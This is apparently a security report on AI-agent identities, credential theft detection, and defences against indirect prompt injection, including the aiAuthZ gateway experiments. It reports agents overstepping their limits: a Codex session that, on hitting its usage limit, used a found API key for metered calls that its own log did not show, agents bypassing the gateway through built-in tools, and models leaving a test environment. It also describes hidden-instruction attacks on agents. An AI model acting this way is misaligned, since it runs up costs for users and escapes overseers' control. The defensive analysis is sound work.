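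| Zavrak | 4,402 agent sessions (RAS-Eval) | Altered tool calls or responses | 92.7% | 7.1% of sessions |
| Zavrak | 999 agent sessions (ATBench) | Several kinds of attack on agents | 64.3% | 27.4% of sessions |

There is good reason to be very cautious about the high detection rates that Pandey and colleagues report. They labelled their synthetic records using ranges of the same risk score that their system calculates, so the rates partly measure how well the system agrees with its own score. Their attack results also cover all 1,275 simulated attack records, although the test set held back from training should have contained only about 255.

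In the imitation test, the simulated thief watched the owner for 72 hours, then copied the owner's timing and kept to 80% of the usual rate. All 45 attacks that escaped detection came in the first seven days of the owner's baseline. Monitoring has the same blind spot when an agent gets a new key, so the firm should use stricter limits for the first weeks. Employees travelling abroad caused 38% of the false alarms, which doesn't apply to agents, but another 31% came from automated software deployment, whose bursts of calls look much like an agent's.

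Shavit's test is the closest to impersonation and has the worst result. He gave twelve invented users their own typical mix of tasks, then had someone with a very different mix take over mid-session. The best detector compared the choice of tools, their arguments and the timing with the user's earlier sessions. It flagged 24.2% of the newcomer's calls, compared with 5% for random guessing. It would also wrongly flag 5% of ordinary calls, which means two or three false alerts in an ordinary session of about 51 calls, or 50,000 a day for a firm making a million calls a day.

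Shavit also tried checking each call against the task the user had requested. This was no better than guessing, because the newcomer requested new tasks and the calls matched them. He suggests comparing calls with a person's standing role instead, but didn't test it. The invoice agent has such a role, written down in the register, so an impostor using its key may be easier to notice than a newcomer among Shavit's users, though this hasn't been measured.

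In Zavrak's tests, attacks were easier to detect when the detector had the text of the calls. A detector given only the tool names, the length of the responses and a numerical code for the arguments scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the text of the arguments and responses, a similar detector scored 0.92 and the best one 0.975. An external service's log contains mostly the first kind of information, while a broker can store the text, with some loss of privacy. However, Zavrak's attackers changed only the content of calls, not their pattern. A thief who exports a customer database changes the pattern too, so simple log fields may detect impersonation better than they detected Zavrak's attacks.

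Zavrak also shows how easily such scores become inflated. When the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data, the score with simple fields rose from 0.64 to 0.90 because the detector had learned to recognise tasks rather than attacks. *TraceAegis* (2025) compares agents' actions with templates of normal behaviour. Zavrak reports that it performs very well, but it needs labelled templates for each kind of work. He also cites a detector trained on 35,000 synthetic records that wrongly flagged two thirds of harmless activity.

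Canale's systems performed much worse outside the conditions he had designed them for. His best system's detection rate fell from 97% to 30% on attack types that he added after tuning the rules. On a real log of logins from the Los Alamos laboratory, his systems found the planted attackers only once without exceeding the limit on false alarms. Like many firms' agent logs today, that log came from a single source and had no tables linking people to devices.

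He also tested language models to screen alerts before people read them. The models dismissed about 90% of the false alerts, but they also dismissed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that the system had detected. Attackers could make this worse by putting a plausible excuse in a field they controlled, such as a ticket number or the name of the client software. In a later version, fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to people and let the model dismiss only some of the rest. The model then missed no attacks in the first three simulations and four in the next three.

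### From the alert to a working agent

Suppose the payment company's log arrives every few minutes, and reconciliation has just turned up the 4,800.00 payout:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 14:35 | The firm's software lowers the invoice agent's limit at the payment company to 100.00 per payout and alerts the person on duty. |
| 14:38 | She confirms that nobody made the payment by hand, and revokes the agent's key and tokens at the payment company. |
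| 14:40 | She asks the payment company to stop the transfer and searches the logs for everything else the key did. |
| 16:10 | She loads a new key into the broker, sends one small payment as a test and lets the waiting bills go through. |

Lowering the limit is a form of throttling, which slows an identity without stopping it, so it suits uncertain alerts. If only one case in eleven is real, revoking a key at every alert would stop ten legitimate agents for each real case. *Prevent data exfiltration* similarly advises watching network traffic broadly but blocking only what is confirmed or highly likely to be harmful. Use of a decoy key, or a payout that the broker never sent, is close enough to certain evidence for the software to act by itself, but a call at an odd hour is not.

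Automatic action is also the only kind fast enough to stop some thefts. Pandey and colleagues estimate that their system would need about 10 seconds to judge a call and up to 30 more to end the session. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes a product that waits for a person to review each case before it blocks an agent. This avoids needless stoppages, but a thief could finish an export like the one at Cloudflare before anyone opened the alert. Microsoft lets customers automatically block agents based on each agent's risk, and says this doesn't affect other agents. However, it calculates all its agent warnings after the login, so the block may come late.

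The detector and the block have to use the same name for the agent. MuleSoft tells customers to read that name from the same token field for both, for example the `act` field, which names the acting agent. If the detector used the agent's name and the block used the employee's, the firm would lock out the employee, j.lind, and leave the agent running. MuleSoft's block works only at the firm's own gateway, so someone still has to revoke a copied key at the provider.

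Tracing starts with the last call that definitely came from the agent and covers every service that accepted the stolen credential. The person on duty needs to know what the thief read as well as what the thief changed, because the data may contain more keys. She should preserve the evidence before anyone repairs the machine. METR copied the compromised server's disk and the researcher's laptop before wiping the laptop.

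Before restoring the agent, the firm has to find out how the thief got the key, or the new key may be stolen the same way. It should leave the old key's decoys and alerts in place, since a thief often tries again. It also has to remove the thief's calls from the agent's baseline. If a week of 300 extra calls an hour stays in the record, the detector will treat 500 calls an hour as normal.

Closing the alert correctly matters for the same reason. Microsoft offers one button that marks a false alarm and tells the system not to flag similar activity again, and another for activity that was harmless this time but should still raise an alert. An analyst who presses the first button after an unusual but authorised export may switch off the warning for a later unauthorised one.

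## What if the agent is tricked while using its own identity?

Sometimes the harmful call comes from the agent itself. Suppose j.lind asks the support agent to settle an open case about a late parcel. The customer's email ends with a sentence in white text on a white background, telling the reader to refund order 90417 as well and send the money to a certain bank account. j.lind can't see the sentence, but the model receives it with the rest of the email and requests the refund:

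```
15:20:08 refund.create 480.00 order=90417 user=j.lind actor=support-agent key=..K81M ip=203.0.113.32 result=ok
```

An attacker can trick an agent through indirect prompt injection, which *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes as placing malicious instructions in material the agent will later read, such as a web page or a document. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent. This works because the model receives the user's request and the material it is working on as one body of text, and it may follow an instruction from either.

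The support agent has become a confused deputy, a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The term goes back to a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. *OWASP ASI03* (2026), a guide by the security vendor Adversa AI, summarises how a user tricked the compiler into overwriting billing files that the user couldn't touch directly. The attempt succeeded without a stolen password because the compiler was allowed to write to those files.

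An agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because almost any text it reads might change what it does. It also often has access to several companies' systems. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides on threats to agents, cites EchoLeak, an attack in which an email led Microsoft's Copilot assistant to leak data using the victim's permissions.

### What the identity checks miss

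The 480.00 refund passes every identity check. The key is genuine, the call comes from the agent's registered address, and any signature is valid because the agent's own broker made it. Both j.lind and the agent are allowed to issue refunds, so the intersection of their permissions also allows this one. Log reconciliation shows no mismatch, because the broker did send the call.

Separate identities still limit the damage. If the hidden sentence had been an instruction to pay a supplier, the payment service would have rejected the request, because only the invoice agent's key allows supplier payments. The log also shows which agent made the call, so the firm can suspend only that agent.

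But the log can't show whether anyone wanted the refund. It names j.lind, who asked for help with a different order, but not the person who wrote the email. Sotiropoulos advises firms to log the provenance of agents' actions, meaning where the information behind them came from. The broker's entry could list the documents the agent had read before it requested the refund. If it listed thirty, an investigator would still have to work out which one contained the instruction.

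### What OWASP means by identity abuse

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, released a list for agents in December 2025. Its third entry, ASI03, is "Identity & Privilege Abuse". The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), describes this risk in agents: "leaked credentials let them operate far beyond their intended scope". ASI01, agent goal hijack, covers hidden instructions, and ASI02 covers harmful use of legitimate tools.

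Sotiropoulos, who chairs the list, gives a fuller definition on a slide marked as a release candidate. When permissions are too loosely limited, or agents delegate them on the fly, one agent can gain another's rights or impersonate it. This may happen through a cached credential, an inherited role or a permission that nobody meant to delegate.

In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding assistant holds a powerful token for GitHub, where a company keeps its code. During a handover of work, the token leaks to a less privileged agent that coordinates tasks. An attacker sends that agent a crafted request, and it uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public. Sotiropoulos calls the coordinating agent a confused deputy.

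If each token stayed with its own agent, separate identities would help here because the coordinating agent's token wouldn't allow the deletion. They wouldn't prevent the refund in the parcel case, because the support agent needs permission to issue refunds for its ordinary work and the attacker abused that permission. Still, Adversa AI's description of identity as a force multiplier for the other risks is fair, because a hijacked agent can do only as much harm as its credentials allow.

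### Rules for each call

A firm can reduce the remaining risk by checking what each call would do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests a useful principle: information an agent reads may inform a decision without granting authority. The customer's email can tell the agent that a parcel is missing, but it can't authorise a refund. The broker might therefore apply these rules:

```
refund.create, support-agent
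order:     belongs to the customer in the open case
amount:    no more than the customer paid, minus earlier refunds
pay to:    the card that paid for the order
per day:   500.00 for each employee the agent acts for
approval:  by a person, above 100.00
```

If order 90417 belongs to a different customer, the hidden request breaks the first rule. It breaks the third rule either way, because the money would go to a new account. The broker has to take the customer's name and card details from the firm's own records, because the hidden sentence could change any details the agent supplies.

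An attacker who knows the rules might order something for 40.00, receive it, and hide an instruction to refund it. The refund call would satisfy every rule, because none of them can verify whether the parcel arrived. The rules do limit the loss on each order to what the attacker paid.

Some attacks contain no instructions. Kim and colleagues list malicious data, such as a false value for a financial detail, separately from prompt injection. A forged bill with a new bank account number could mislead the invoice agent, and a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would miss it. ToolFence, a system covered in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, checks where sensitive values in a call came from. With such a check, the invoice agent could take a supplier's account number from the supplier register but not from the bill.

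Other designs also consider what the agent has done earlier. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* proposes judging every action by the agent's identity, its authorised task and the resources it has already touched. That history can only reduce what the agent is allowed to do. For example, an agent that has read customer records might lose permission to contact outside addresses. This approach suits a research agent, which can finish its reading before it writes a report. The approach is harder to apply to a support agent, which has to act on messages from strangers. It couldn't do its job if reading a message removed its permission to issue refunds.

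A person who approves refunds can judge some of what the rules can't. If the agent issues 200 refunds a day and 12 are above 100.00, a person has to review only those 12, which is manageable. An attacker could keep each refund below the threshold, but five refunds of 99.00 would total 495.00, and the daily limit would block the sixth.

The approver needs information that the agent didn't write. Sotiropoulos describes an assistant that reports a supplier payment as safe because "policy requirements were verified", although a false entry in its memory had influenced the check. A finance employee trusts the report and approves a fraudulent payment. An approval screen should therefore show the payee, amount and account number from the payment request next to the firm's own records. If the account number is new, somebody can call the supplier on a phone number already on file.

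### How well did aiAuthZ work?

A firm can also tie each call to the person whose message started the work. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, built a gateway that does this and runs on a separate machine from the agent. Applied to the support agent, it would work as follows:

1. j.lind's program signs each message she sends with a secret key. The signature covers her name, the session, a digest of the text, the time and a single-use number.
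2. The gateway checks the signature. It rejects a message if the time is more than five minutes out or if it has already seen the number. It then records j.lind as the active user.
3. When the agent wants to use a tool, its request has to cite her most recent verified message.
4. The gateway looks up her role, checks the details of the call against the rules and any rate limit, and allows or refuses it.

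Suppose a contractor in a shared chat writes that the head of payments has approved a transfer. The gateway uses the signature to identify the contractor as the author, so it applies the contractor's permissions regardless of the message's content.

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks, two of which put false material in documents that the model retrieved. He adapted them from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make live agents misbehave. The table gives the number of attacks in which a model requested the dangerous action:

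| Model | Attacks attempted |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.2, MiMo V2.5 Pro, MiniMax M3, Sonnet 5 | 2 of 8 each |
| GPT-5 mini, Kimi K2.6, Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3 of 8 each |
| GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.5, Opus 4.8 | 4 of 8 each |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5 of 8 each |
| Qwen3 Max | 3 of 4 (rate limits cut the test short) |

More expensive models weren't reliably safer. Opus 4.8 cost about 20 times as much per case as the cheapest model and still attempted half the attacks.

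These are worst-case figures. Kodathala ran each attack five times, with different settings for how varied the model's output could be, and counted an attempt if any run produced the dangerous request. A model that produced the request in 10% of runs would have a 41% chance of being counted (1 − 0.9⁵), if the runs were independent. This is still a sensible measure of risk, because an attacker can send the same email many times.

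With the gateway in place, none of the dangerous requests reached a tool. Kodathala acknowledges that this result was close to guaranteed, because the test always treated the caller as someone other than the agent's owner and the gateway's policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners. The test does show that the rules worked the same way whichever model the agent used, and that each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds.

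A content classifier, which looks for harmful text, flagged only four of the eight attacks. The other four read like ordinary requests and were attacks only because the person asking had no right to the result. A classifier would have the same difficulty with "refund order 90417".

Kodathala also compared the full design with simpler versions on nine cases from *Agents of Chaos*. The full design blocked all nine, rules alone, which check the details of each call, blocked four, and delegation tokens alone blocked none. In the five cases that the rules missed, the attacker used a tool that the owner legitimately needed. The rules didn't take into account who was asking, so they could only allow the tool for everyone or for nobody. Kodathala wrote the simpler versions himself, so the comparison shows what each part of his design contributes, but it doesn't measure how well competing products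 work.

Signing messages does little in the parcel case, because the hidden sentence takes effect while j.lind is the active user, and she is allowed to issue refunds. Kodathala acknowledges that identity binding doesn't constrain an injection that acts under the active user's own authority. Only the rules on amounts, recipients and rates can stop it.

A second experiment is closer to that situation. It used the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark from 2024, and tested each model and defence on 20 combinations of a user's task and a hidden instruction. No attack succeeded against Fable 5 or Gemini 3 Flash, even without a defence. But with so few trials, the true success rate could be as high as about 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The models' developers may also have trained them against an attack this old.

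Fable 5 also completed none of its users' tasks when an attack was present, so in this small test at least, an attacker could stop the work without being able to steal money. Gemini 3 Flash completed 60% of its tasks under attack. Two attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded while spotlighting, a defence that marks outside text so the model can recognise it, was in use.

The gateway blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. It used a list of known payees to block them, not signed messages, so any other system with the same list would have blocked them too. The list also stopped a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced the task completion rate in runs without an attack from 100% to 80% for both models. The invoice agent would have this problem with every new supplier, so its broker should send first payments to a person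 for approval instead of refusing them.

In a third test, Kodathala took a harmless log, hid one instruction to send out data in the middle of it, and repeated the test with longer logs. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused when the log was about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) but complied at 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000. GPT-5 mini refused at every length. A firm that tests its agent only with short emails could miss a weakness that appears with long ones.

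All these results come from one researcher testing his own system, and they don't include a direct comparison with defences that run inside the agent's program. Kodathala lists other limits. Several individually permitted calls can add up to something harmful. The gateway also holds a copy of j.lind's signing key, so its records can't prove to an outsider that she sent a message. An agent can also bypass the gateway if it has another way to act. When Kodathala left the built-in tools of two agent programs switched on, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway.

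### A key that nobody assigned to the agent

An agent may also act with a credential that belongs to something else, even without an attacker. Adversa AI gives the example of an agent that is asked to help with a code review and also reads secrets in configuration files it can open.

dev112 (2026), in *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, describes such a case on OpenAI's user forum. It is one person's account, and nobody seems to have verified it independently. In July 2026, dev112 divided a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, under a flat-rate subscription. One session reached its usage limit. According to the post, it then wrote programs that called OpenAI's metered API, where the customer pays for each use, with a key from a settings file in the folder where it was working. The key belonged to dev112's own application.

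The programs made 1,917 requests in one day, which cost about $453. They also used a Google key from the same file. The job's instructions ruled out ChatGPT's website but didn't mention the metered API, because dev112 had never planned to use it.

Codex's own request log showed none of these calls because Codex had started separate programs that contacted the API directly. The log showed only that Codex had run a script. dev112 found the charges on the billing dashboard. The post quotes a reply from OpenAI's support staff that explains how such usage would be billed, but the reply is conditional and doesn't confirm what happened.

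If the account is accurate, OpenAI's service couldn't distinguish the agent from the application, because it received only the application's key. The tricked support agent, by contrast, could still be identified. dev112's production application and the agent also shared a Google key, so dev112 couldn't tell how much of the Google bill came from the agent.

The same month, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that models under evaluation had left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems.

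dev112 now tells agents not to use metered services and to stop when they reach a limit. This costs nothing and might have prevented the charges, but it depends on the model following the instruction, and a hidden sentence in a document could contradict it. Moving the key out of the agent's reach works whatever the model decides. The firm can run the agent in a container that holds only the files for its task, under a user account that can't open other programs' settings. Programs that the agent starts should have to run inside the same container, or they could read what the agent can't.

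The firm can test this by logging in as the agent and searching for keys in every file and environment variable the agent can read. If the firm uses a credential broker, the search should find no keys to external services. If a coding agent has to run an application that needs such a key, the firm can give it a separate test key with a low spending limit that the provider enforces. dev112 had set a $600 monthly limit, but the July bill still came to $812.47.

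Kodathala also describes a network setup that would block the route Codex reportedly used. The agent runs on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway, and it has no access to the host computer's files. A program written by the agent would then have to send its calls through the gateway, which would check and log them even if they were missing from the agent's own log.
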